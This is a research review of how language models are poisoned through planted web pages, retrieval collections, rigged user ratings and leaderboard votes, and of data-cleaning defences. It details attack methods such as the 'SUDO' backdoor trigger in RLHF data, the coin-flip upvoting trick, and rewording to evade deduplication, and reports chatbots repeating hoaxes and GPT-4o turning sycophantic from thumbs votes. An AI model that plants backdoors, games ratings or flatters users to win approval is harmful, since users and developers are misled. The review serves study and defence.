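A chatbot that searches the web reads only a few pages before it answers. An operator who wants to influence the answer only has to outnumber the other pages that the search returns, not everything published on the topic. Auditors of commercial chatbots can't control which pages the chatbot reads, so other researchers have built systems in which they choose what the model reads. Journalists, pranksters, companies and at least one government have also planted pages on the live web.

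### Repetition and reputation

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how 13 open models choose between conflicting sources. Each prompt contained two tables about an invented person, company or other entity, so the models could not rely on what they had learned in training. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose one version. The researchers attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, private individuals or social media users.

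To measure a model's preference for one source over another, the researchers recorded the probability it gave to answer A, first with both tables unsourced and then with sources added. If a model gives A 50% at first, and 65% once A's table is attributed to a newspaper and B's to a private individual, its preference for the newspaper is 15 percentage points. Subtracting the first figure removes the effect of anything else that made A more likely. They also ran every prompt with the tables in both orders, because models tend to favour a particular position.

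Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual, and government agencies generally ranked highest. All the models favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. The sources were fictional, so the models were responding to names and descriptions, which anyone who runs a website can choose freely.

In the next experiment, a government agency supported one version and social media users supported the other. The researchers varied how the users' version appeared.

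| Support for the social media version | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables, each from a different user | 33.9 |
| One table that names both users | 6.2 |
| Two identical tables, both from the same user | 30.0 |

The models favoured one agency over two users who agreed with each other when the users' claim appeared in one table, but switched to the users when the table appeared twice. They switched even when both copies came from the same user, although the second copy added no evidence. Repeating the text therefore had far more effect than adding sources. A network that posts one article on many sites could benefit if a search returns several copies.

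Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore repetition reduced the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues reduced it more by retraining a copy of Gemma 3 4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table as the original model answered them without the repetition. They also added an instruction to consider the sources' credibility. In choices between a government agency and a table with no source, repetition changed the original model's preference by 45.9 points and the retrained model's by 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The retrained model kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency.

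The remedy worked on government agencies and social media users even though the retraining had used only newspapers and private individuals. But the researchers tried it on only one small model, with multiple-choice questions about tables. They acknowledge that removing duplicates would also have worked in this simple setting, though repeated claims are harder to match on real web pages. The remedy also preserves the model's preference for official-sounding names, so it offers little protection against a propaganda site that calls itself an institute.

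### Planted texts in a document collection

Many retrieval systems search a fixed collection, such as a copy of Wikipedia, instead of the live web. In *PoisonedRAG*, an early test of such systems, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose a false answer to each question in a set and added five texts supporting each answer to a collection of about 2.7 million. On one standard set of questions, the system then gave the false answer 97% of the time. Each planted text had to rank among the most relevant for its question and mislead the model once retrieved. The attacker needed no access to the existing texts or the model, but had to know the question in advance and be able to add text to the collection.

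A success rate this high depends on the collection containing little else that answers the question. If a system reads five texts per question and only one or two in the collection give the right answer, five planted texts can make up most of what it reads. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, repeated the attack on the same set of questions and measured a success rate of 62%. When they added more texts with the correct answer, it fell to 11%. On another set, it fell from 81% to 20%. These drops would be expected if planted text works mainly in data voids, and they suggest that publishing more accurate material is a defence. The defence is only partial, because the success rate of a newer attack, designed to need just one text, fell only from 88% to 50%.

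*Architecture Matters* (2026) tested that newer attack on four designs of retrieval system. All four retrieved the planted text almost every time, but the simplest gave the false answer in 83% of cases and the most robust in 27%, so the difference came from how each system handled conflicting texts after finding them. An earlier test reported a rate of 95% for the simplest design, but it also counted correct answers that mentioned the false one. Audits of Russian propaganda have the same difficulty distinguishing answers that repeat a false claim from answers that endorse it.

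### One false article at the top of the results

Models differ greatly in how often false text leads them to wrong answers. *RAGStress* (2026) tested five models on 700 exam questions, each accompanied by retrieved text. When the text was accurate, every model answered at least 98.6% of the questions correctly. When the text contained falsified facts, Claude Opus still answered 74.7% correctly. Another model answered only 29.9% correctly, even though it had done slightly better than Claude Opus without any retrieved text. Moderate contradictions could also reduce accuracy more than blatant ones.

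In these tests, the researchers gave the model the text. Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *Synthetic Web*, instead let models search for themselves in four invented miniature webs with 15,476 articles in total. Several independent articles supported each true claim. For each of 587 questions, Shah and Ozgur wrote one plausible false article and placed it first in the results of the model's first search. The models could then search again and read as many other articles as they needed.

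GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%. The models rarely searched more when the sources disagreed, and they remained confident in their wrong answers. Most of the documents supported the correct answer, but in this test the position of a single false article affected the models' answers more than the number of accurate articles did.

All six models were OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025, so current chatbots may do better. The researchers also put the false article in the top position. On the real web, an operator would have to outrank every other page on the subject to get it there.

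### Comments on pages that AI agents often retrieve

An operator can avoid that competition by adding text to a page that already ranks well. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied three open-source agents that run many searches and write a report with citations. They asked the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing a restaurant. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from platforms where the public can post, mostly Reddit. The agents also retrieved the same pages repeatedly, and one retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products.

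The researchers then simulated a comment on the most frequently retrieved page of this kind for each topic. They intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words promoting something that did not exist, so no false text appeared on the live web. In one case, the agent recommended an invented Mexican restaurant near Austin alongside real ones.

| Agent | Runs that retrieved the planted text | Share of those reports naming the invented item | Share of all reports naming it |
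|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The agents normally saw only short extracts from Reddit, so a planted passage of 13 words was a large share of the text. When the researchers supplied whole threads with a longer planted passage, it made up at most 4% of what the agents read. Even so, 30–53% of the reports that drew on an altered page named the invented item.

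Success also depended on the topic. Among runs that retrieved the planted text, an invented roadside assistance company appeared in 45–100% of reports, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency investment appeared in at most 30%. For weight-loss supplements, the agents never retrieved the altered page, probably because health authorities and similar sites dominated the search results.

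All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model released in 2024. The researchers couldn't test commercial agents without posting false text publicly, so they counted how often those agents cited platforms where the public can post. These platforms made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's citations and 0.4% of OpenAI Deep Research's, so the risk probably varies considerably between products.

### Invented facts planted as tests

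In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first, citing a championship that never took place. ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews repeated the claim within about a day. Gizmodo reported that Claude did not, either because it was more discerning or because it was slower to find the page.

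*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) describes the test as a problem with training, but the chatbots repeated the claim so quickly that they must have found the article by searching. Hardly anyone else had written about journalists and hot dogs, so the article had almost no competition.

The false answer did not last long. When Gizmodo asked Google the question again, the AI Overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive eating. On 25 February, a reader of Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok that still named Germain as champion, but with the explanation that he had made up the contest. By then, news coverage had filled the data void that had made the hoax possible.

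Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tried something similar with medicine. She invented a condition called bixonimania, a word that no genuine medical text uses. Several popular chatbots presented it as a possible cause of sore, itchy eyes after long screen use, according to Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. It is harder to tell in this case whether the chatbots picked up the term through search or training, because a made-up term that stays online for months can reach a model either way.

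### Companies seeking recommendations

Marketers also adapt web content so that chatbots find and cite it, a practice they call "generative engine optimisation". One common tactic is a blog post in which a company ranks the best products in its field and puts its own first. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, Germain described a study in which ChatGPT cited such posts in about 44% of cases when asked for the best product of some kind. That figure doesn't show that the company's product was a bad choice, or that ChatGPT would have recommended something else without the post.

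After a draft of the study on research agents became public, moderators of Reddit forums about medical supplements said that people were already planting promotional text there, and changed their moderation in response. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov then adapted 460 questions from such forums and simulated an attack promoting a compound that doesn't exist. The agent retrieved the planted text for 21.5% of the questions and named the compound in 10% of its reports. The researchers did not measure how long such posts survive moderation on Reddit.

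Harold Triedman, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that a short text can be particularly effective at influencing a model's answer if it closely resembles the user's question. A useful page may also resemble a common question because it answers it directly, so resemblance alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from good writing.

### The Reddit group and the rabies story

In January 2026, Reddit users created r/poisonai, a forum where they post absurd falsehoods, hoping AI companies will collect them. The Tom's Guide article *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* gives examples, including a ruling that vanilla soy lattes are legally three-bean soup. The forum had about 46,000 followers by August.

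One post claimed that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026 after catching it from Vice President JD Vance, and that Vance had died at the age of 205. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary then gave users the same cause and date of death for Trump, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). In one screenshot, the user had asked when Trump died of rabies, a question that assumes the claim and would mostly match pages that make it.

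News reports attribute the error to the forum, which probably did start the story. But the summary cited wkna49.com and ABC News, according to a report listed by the AI Incident Database. The falsehood may have reached DuckDuckGo through another site, or the model may have attached a reputable source to a claim it found elsewhere.

The false answer appeared in June, and AdNews found it apparently corrected by 19 August, so it lasted ten weeks at most and possibly only a few days. AdNews wrote that the model had absorbed the story, but the timing again suggests that the answer came from search rather than training. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the forum because its posts were clearly satire. DuckDuckGo's summary presented the death as fact, although human readers could tell from the vice president's stated age of 205 that the story was a joke.

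### Israeli-funded websites

Israel has funded a campaign in the United States under a contract that calls for websites and content "to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". The contract documents the campaign's purpose, whereas observers have had to infer why the Pravda network publishes so much. Clock Tower X, a firm run by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, had to disclose the contract under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, a US law on lobbying and publicity for foreign governments. Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using websites to influence ChatGPT and Claude, according to the newspaper's article *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*.

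Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reported that his team built nine websites. The team also created a simulated AI platform to test which content a chatbot would be most likely to use. According to the Quincy Institute (2026), a Washington think tank that favours a more restrained US foreign policy, most of the sites had only a few hundred visitors a month. The institute puts the whole contract at $46.5 million, but that also covers search engine optimisation, so the cost of the websites alone is unclear.

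The news site Drop Site asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States. Perplexity answered "Yes" and listed Allyvia.org, one of Parscale's sites, as its top source. Microsoft Copilot also cited his sites. Clock Tower X (2026) filed a page from Allyvia.org with the US Justice Department. The page carries a notice that the firm distributes it on behalf of the State of Israel, but someone who reads only a chatbot's answer may not see that notice.

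A second Israeli-funded project looked more like flooding the web. The website of the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 reports totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days, according to The Guardian's *Fake US thinktank set up and funded by Israel* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026) reported that none named an author. An American firm, Piro, created the site and had received $900,000 from the Israeli government, according to Common Dreams.

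Piro filed at least one of the reports with the Justice Department on 7 August, so the connection was on record a week before the first news story about the site. The Guardian reported that after that story appeared, the institute added a page about its funding, where it said that an earlier version had denied receiving outside money and that the denial was true when written.

YAC News' *DOJ filings show Israel's $46.5m Parscale contract included a plan* (2026) reports that Perplexity, Copilot and ChatGPT have all cited material from the wider campaign. But Wullman's *A Fictitious Institute and Hundreds of Articles* (2026), a Hebrew report for the Israeli news site Ynet, reports that officials concede the results have been far from impressive. Judging by the experiments, Gaza is also a difficult target, since a search on almost any aspect of the war returns pages from major newspapers, the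 United Nations and human rights groups. The sites have a better chance with narrow questions that few others have addressed, such as the benefits of basing US computing facilities in Israel.

### Why cases do not give a rate

A single wrong answer shows that a planted page can reach users, but not how often it does. In most of these cases, the person asking knew what had been planted. Few other people would ask which journalist eats the most hot dogs. News outlets also have little reason to report on planted pages that no chatbot repeated, so the number of failed attempts is unknown.

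Another weakness of the political cases is that a chatbot might have given the same answer without the planted page. Perplexity could have endorsed military cooperation with Israel based on other sources or on what its model learned in training. To find out, Drop Site would have had to ask the same question many times with Allyvia.org available and many times with it blocked. The invented facts are stronger evidence that planted pages changed the answers, because those facts had no other source.

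The simulated attacks do give rates, but only for questions the researchers chose because the topics seemed vulnerable. Estimating the real frequency would require a random sample of the questions people ask and a record of the pages each chatbot read before answering.

### When the page disappears

Because retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged, a chatbot has to find a planted page again each time someone asks. If the publisher deletes the page or the search engine ranks it lower, the effect can end without any retraining. Better coverage can also end it while the page stays online, as happened with the hot-dog article. Tian and Rizoiu's models, by contrast, kept giving false answers after further training on text without the falsehood.

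Deleting a planted page doesn't always remove its text from chatbot answers immediately. Search engines update their indexes with a delay, so a chatbot may still retrieve an old extract, and other sites may have copied the text. If Common Crawl saved the page before its publisher removed it, the page can still enter a later training corpus.

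## Experiments with flooded user feedback

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer may become training data. Unlike a planted web page, a rating used in training can change the model's weights, and therefore its answers to all users. Ratings are also added during post-training, so they avoid the stage that removed most of the planted brand preferences in pretraining experiments.

### From a vote to a reward

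Developers commonly turn ratings into a training signal through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, describe a standard version:

1. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one.
2. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score.
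3. The language model writes new answers, and the reward model scores them.
4. The training procedure adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

If answers A and B have scores a and b, the reward model estimates the probability that a person prefers A as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

If 80 of 100 raters prefer A, the formula fits their votes best when A's score is ln(80/20), or about 1.39, above B's. If a coordinated group then adds 61 votes for B, B leads by 81 to 80 and gets a slightly higher score, so the next step pushes the language model towards B. Votes on unrelated questions don't affect this calculation, although a real reward model also generalises from votes on similar questions.

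Some methods don't use a reward model. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains it on single answers marked good or bad, so it suits feedback from thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

### Few people rate answers

Most users never rate anything, so those who do have a disproportionate influence. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model trained at Meta on the heart-shaped "Love" reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can give. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received one, too few for a model to learn much from, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in a training set of one million examples.

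If the 100,000 reactions in that set were all different, they came from about 100 million messages. A thousand accounts that each added one reaction would have reacted to only 0.001% of the messages, but supplied 0.1% of the training examples and 1% of the positive ones. On a subject that few people ask about, they could have supplied nearly all the positive examples.

Han and colleagues call user feedback "occasionally adversarial", but they left adversarial examples in the data and relied on a separate safety score to limit the damage. That score penalises harmful answers, so it might miss a falsehood that sounds harmless. But Love reactions mostly reflect tone, and users gave them especially in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Flooding this system would therefore probably change a chatbot's tone more than its factual claims.

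### Dishonest raters and a secret word

Rando and Tramèr measured how many false ratings it takes to plant a backdoor. They took a public set of ratings from Anthropic, in which people had picked the less harmful of two answers. In some examples, they added the trigger "SUDO" to the prompt and swapped the chosen and rejected answers.

Altering 212 ratings, or 0.5% of the total, was enough to corrupt a reward model with 7 billion parameters. When trained on unaltered ratings, the model scored the safer answer higher in 73% of test pairs. When trained on the altered ratings, it did so in about 43% of pairs if the prompt contained the trigger and about 75% if it didn't, so a test without the trigger would not have revealed the change.

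Changing the language model itself took about ten times as many false ratings. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters gave harmful answers to the trigger only when about 5% of the ratings, or roughly 2,100, were false. When all the altered examples were about murder, 3% was enough, but the harmful answers were then mostly limited to that subject. An attacker has less control at this stage because the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them.

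Rando and Tramèr consider 5% likely to be impractical. That is reasonable for a developer who hires its raters, as in their study, but less so for public feedback. At Meta's rate of one reaction per 1,000 messages, false reactions to about one message in 19,000 would make up 5% of all reactions. They also assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer reused the attacker's prompts in the reinforcement learning stage.

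### One user's votes

People who rate a public chatbot's answers can't write those answers, so they can upvote a false claim only if the model makes it. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple way around this. The user tells the model to flip a coin and reply with one of two sentences, either that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle or that it is not a recognised species. The user then upvotes the first, false sentence whenever it appears.

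The prompt works best when both sentences are about equally likely. If the model never produces the false sentence, users can't upvote it, and if it always does, the model learns little from the upvote. Ending the prompt with the question "What is a wag?" makes the model more likely to repeat the rewarded sentence when someone later asks that question without the coin flip.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the feedback and trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, mostly with KTO. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection of ordinary preferences. The table shows how often the model gave the planted answer after training.

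| Planted content | Type of question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, coin flip only | Choice of two answers | 5% | 51% |
| Invented animals, coin flip plus question | Choice of two answers | 5% | 65% |
| False financial news | Choice of two answers | 34% | 81% |
| Insecure code | Choice of two answers | Not stated | 53% |
| Insecure code | Open-ended | Not stated | 60% |

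Random guessing between two options would give 50%, so the rise to 51% means that the model had lost its preference for the truth, not that it had adopted the false claim about wags. The results for financial news were stronger and depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. Souly and colleagues similarly found that backdoors require a near-constant number of poisoned examples, but 100 ordinary examples for each poisoned one is a low ratio for a product with millions of users.

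The attack mostly failed when the researchers asked open-ended questions about the animals or the news, which is how people normally use a chatbot. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model returned to its earlier answers. In a preliminary test with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, it gave the planted answer 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to plant, probably because the model could already write it and the attack only had to make it do so more often.

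The weak point seems to be the reliance on the coin flip rather than preference training itself. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, which an ordinary user cannot do, the model repeated them in 93% of open-ended answers. The effect also depended on the training method. Hillel and colleagues describe the results with DPO as comparable, but report an effect of only 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones.

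GPT-5 also produced the planted sentence 43% of the time when given the coin-flip prompt. So the first half of the attack works on a commercial model, but the researchers could not test whether upvotes would change the model. The simulation had no limits on ratings per account and no filter for repetitive prompts, and hundreds of coin flips about the same animal would be easy to spot. A more careful group could vary the wording and spread its ratings over many accounts, which is a form of Sybil attack.

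### Rigged votes in model rankings

Dishonest voting is easier to study in public rankings of models because some rankings publish their votes. On Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site then calculates a score for each model with the same kind of formula that reward models use.

To promote a model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a simple classifier based on word counts recognised them with more than 95% accuracy for most models, given suitable prompts. In simulations with real voting records, moving the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes. To cast them, the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts, because the site picks models at random and rarely picked the target. Models with fewer votes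 were easier to move, and 381 votes lifted the model in 129th place by four positions.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) wasted fewer prompts by voting in every contest, not just those that included the target model they wanted to promote. Because all the scores are linked, a vote against the model ranked just above the target helps the target even when it isn't in the contest. With 20,000 rigged votes and perfect knowledge of which model was which, this method raised models by about ten places on average, compared with four for voting only when the target appeared.

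Very few votes can separate two models near the top of a leaderboard. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) found that deleting two human votes from an Arena dataset, about 0.003% of the total according to The Decoder, swapped first and second place. But the researchers searched for the most influential votes, and both models were versions of GPT-4, so two random votes would rarely have such an effect.

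Arena uses bot detection and limits on voting. When the first of these studies appeared in January 2025, Arena's developers were adding logins and further checks, and said they knew of no real attempts to manipulate the ranking. These measures make an attack more expensive but don't rule it out. When Min and colleagues discarded votes that contradicted the models' past results, their method still raised a model by six or seven places under the strictest setting.

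Rigging a ranking changes which model looks best, but not the models themselves. It could affect them indirectly if developers train on the votes. Developers might want to do so because, in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. The test measured general performance, so the result doesn't show that rigged votes can plant a claim in a model's answers.

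### Microsoft's Tay

People often cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, as the first case of users corrupting a model. Microsoft launched it on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within 24 hours, after users got it to post racist and sexist messages. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent.

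How Tay learned is much less clear. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in "real-time machine learning". IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim from Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", making the experience more personal. This might just mean that Tay remembered details about each user.

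Neither description makes clear whether users' messages changed the model's weights, were added to a store of possible replies, or were just repeated back. Users could tell Tay to repeat their words, which requires no learning. Tay shows that a group can quickly make a public chatbot say offensive things. But it is weak evidence about feedback poisoning, because users sent messages rather than ratings and nobody outside Microsoft could examine the model afterwards.

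### What companies say in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they may train on consumers' conversations and ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may use ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out. If a user who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may still train on the entire conversation.

In 2025, Anthropic began letting consumers choose whether to share their chats for training. Its *Is my data used for model training?* says that the company uses ordinary chats to improve its models if the user allows it. When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on that feedback. Both companies leave conversations in business products out of training by default, though Anthropic may use those that customers submit as feedback.

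These policies describe what the companies may do, but not how many ratings go into a model, how much weight each one has, or how the companies look for coordinated accounts. Anthropic separates feedback from the user's identity before using it. This protects privacy, but could make it harder to notice that many ratings came from one person, unless the company checks beforehand.

### Ratings in deployed products

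The best-documented case of user ratings changing a widely used chatbot involved no attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a reward signal. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the votes probably contributed, but OpenAI made other changes at the same time and did not measure their separate effects.

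Meta also tested the model on real users. The version that Han and colleagues trained most heavily on Love reactions received 28% more of them than the ordinary version. The researchers warn that too much of this training can teach a model to attract Love reactions with closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains even faster. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues wrote in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026) that the company could release a new version of its coding model every five hours, based on signals such as whether users kept the model's edits. Insecure code was the easiest thing to plant in the open-ended tests by Hillel and colleagues, but to plant it in Cursor's model, an attacker would have to imitate programmers at work instead of clicking a button. Cursor also combines billions of tokens from user interactions in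 each cycle and tests every version before release.

These cases show that user feedback can change a deployed model's behaviour, but there appears to be no documented case of a group using ratings to plant a factual claim in a model. Such a change could also be harder to notice than flattery, because a false claim about a minor official, for example, would appear only when someone asked about that person. The flattery appeared in conversations on every subject, yet OpenAI recognised the problem only after release, because its formal tests and its trial with a small group of users had both looked good. It then restored the previous version in about a day.

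## Tests of defences that clean the data

Planted text is easiest to stop before training begins. Developers already discard most of what crawlers collect, but they designed most of their filters to improve text quality. Researchers have tested only a few of these filters against planted text.

### Removing copies

Deduplication tools differ in how loosely they match documents, as *SoftDedup* (2024) describes. Exact matching finds identical passages. Fuzzy methods such as MinHash give each document a short numerical fingerprint, and documents with mostly the same wording get similar fingerprints. Semantic methods, like the one used for the MobileLLM-R2 corpus, compare meaning instead of wording.

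These tools work well against a flood of identical or lightly edited copies. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) reported that 3.0% of the documents in C4, a web corpus, were near-duplicates, compared with 13.6% in RealNews, a collection of news articles. One group in C4 contained 250,933 near-duplicate documents, and a tool that keeps one copy of each text would reduce them to one. Removing duplicates also makes models less likely to memorise text, especially larger models, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

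Rewording defeats most of these tools. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model for 34 European languages. Its developers used a tool that compares five-word sequences and treats a paragraph as a duplicate if more than half of its sequences have appeared before. A 20-word paragraph has 16 such sequences, and changing its fifth and tenth words breaks ten of them. Only six (37.5%) still match, so the tool keeps the paragraph.

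Translated copies also get past these defences. While testing for memorised text, the TildeOpen team found a long Estonian medical document that had entered the training data five times in Estonian and also in translation. Much of the Pravda network's translated output would get through in the same way.

*Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (2022) described detecting text with the same meaning but different words as a challenging open problem. Methods that compare meaning can now detect some of this text, but they could also remove accurate text, such as articles by 20 newspapers that independently reported the same event.

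The amount of text is another limit. The TildeOpen team ran its tool on French and German one source at a time, so a text that appeared in two French datasets could stay in both. The team did not run the tool on English because there was too much text.

### Limits on each source

A developer can also cap the amount of text from any one website. The Pravda network publishes an estimated 3.6 million articles a year across 97 sites. A cap of 1,000 articles per site would leave at most 97,000 of them, or less than 3%. If the developer knew that the sites had a common owner and applied the cap to the owner instead, only 1,000 would remain.

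An operator could get around the per-site cap by spreading articles across more sites. A network of 3,600 sites with 1,000 articles each would lose no articles. It would also be hard to spot, because most sites are small. *Organize the Web* (2025) counted 14.7 million domains with 1,000 documents or fewer in a sample of Common Crawl, and only 18,500 with more.

Whether a cap works also depends on what it counts. In *RefinedGAW* (2026), a corpus of German academic web pages, one host (a website's network name) supplied 9.3% of the tokens in ordinary web pages but only 0.09% of the documents, so a limit on documents would barely affect it. The corpus records where each page came from, so its users can set their own limits, but a limit per host may not restrict an institution, since one institution may have many hosts.

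Some selection methods make a corpus more dependent on a few sources. *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) describes one that raised the share of text from *The Guardian*'s website from 0.12% to 1.12% of the data. This made the data less varied, and a model trained on it did worse on some tests than one trained on randomly chosen text. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) rates whole hosts by the share of their pages that a quality classifier accepts, and warns that these ratings inherit the classifier's biases.

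A developer could require several sources to agree instead of limiting each source. The NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from US, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies, recommends this for web-crawled data because choosing which domains to trust is "ad-hoc and insufficient". In its example, a developer accepts an image caption only if it appears on many websites. The rule would stop someone who controls one site, but not a Sybil attack, in which one attacker uses many sites. It would also reject an investigation that only one newspaper published.

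Giving trusted text more weight is a gentler option. *Putting words into the system's mouth* (2021) tested this on machine translation by repeating reliable translations during training. The repetition partly protected the system, but translation quality fell by more than two points on BLEU, a standard 100-point scale. None of these works tested a source limit against a real influence operation.

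### Quality and topic classifiers

Quality classifiers remove a lot of spam and gibberish, but they do not check facts. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a comment claiming that gravity does not exist in Australia, then added it to a web page in a simulation. The page's quality score was about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

They also let GPT-4.1 revise its comments over several rounds, using feedback on which ones had survived, but the revised comments did not survive significantly more often. The classifier scores a whole page, so the text around a comment probably matters more than the comment itself. That limits what an attacker gains by polishing comments, but a false comment can still get into the corpus if the rest of the page scores well.

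Other classifiers look for a particular subject. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) gives good evidence that removing a subject changes what a model knows. In one version, the researchers rejected every document containing at least two terms from a blocklist. This produced the lowest scores on a test of hazardous knowledge and reduced general knowledge scores by less than one percentage point. In another version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents first, which kept more harmless text but also more unwanted text.

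Even a well-tuned classifier misses some documents. In *DETER* (2026), a classifier for medical text would leave 15% of medical documents in the corpus at the setting that best balanced misses and false alarms. A model's grasp of a subject improves quickly even when only a few documents get through. If a propaganda classifier missed the same share, about 6,000 of the 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl would remain. Such a classifier would probably do worse, because propaganda about a war uses much the same vocabulary as accurate reporting on it.

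*DETER* cites research from 2026 in which even weak classifiers became effective filters when developers made them stricter and accepted more false alarms, though the AI models then did somewhat worse at everything.

### Blocklists of known sites

A domain blocklist removes all pages from the listed sites, regardless of their wording, language or number. It requires few resources, and it suits the Pravda network because researchers have already identified many of its domains. DFRLab recommends auditing archives such as Common Crawl and filtering out harmful material before training. It considers this most urgent for open projects and small developers, which rely more on public data and tend to have weaker controls.

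Blocklists miss text that moves to unlisted sites. According to ISD, RT has evaded EU sanctions through mirror sites, which copy a blocked site under a new address, and through other domains that republish its articles. In Waight and colleagues' study of Chinese state-coordinated text, even a perfect list of government and news sites would have missed 88% of the matching documents.

Lists also lag, because a network can't be added until someone exposes it. A developer can partly make up for this by applying the latest list to old crawls, as the Apertus team did with opt-out requests.

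### The TildeOpen model

TildeOpen is the clearest example of a developer deliberately removing propaganda from training data. Tilde, a language technology company in Latvia, trained the 30-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens. Bergmanis and colleagues believe no one had filtered training data for state propaganda in this way before.

They first examined the 300 most frequent domains in each language and removed unsafe sites, poor machine translations and sources on public and custom blocklists. The blocked sites included Russian outlets under EU sanctions, domains that Latvia's media regulator had restricted, and the Pravda network.

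The remaining Russian text still contained anti-Ukrainian propaganda, so the researchers also filtered it by topic. They used an algorithm to sort the Russian documents into 200 groups, based on which words tend to occur together, and removed every group whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

Bergmanis and colleagues single out Russian because Russian law suppresses opposing views. Since March 2022, people who publicly oppose the war in Ukraine have faced up to 15 years in prison, and Russia has also widened its ban on what it calls LGBT propaganda. They argue that Russian text on these subjects therefore reflects the state's position rather than public opinion, while text in the other languages in their study comes from places where people can disagree openly.

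That contrast is overstated. Li and colleagues found that 6.7% of Serbian pages in Latin script came from government-controlled outlets, compared with 0.9% of Russian pages. TildeOpen's topic filter did not cover Serbian or the other languages in which the Pravda network publishes. The filter also removes text by subject, not viewpoint, so it probably removed independent Russian journalism about the war. Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lost social and cultural detail, such as forum discussions.

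It is unknown whether the filtering worked. The team did not train a second model without it for comparison because that would have cost too much, and did not test the model for political bias because it found no suitable tests in most of these languages. The team warns that the model may still reproduce Russian propaganda. The Estonian test of 60 models on Russian narratives could provide some of the missing evidence, but someone would first have to post-train TildeOpen to answer questions.

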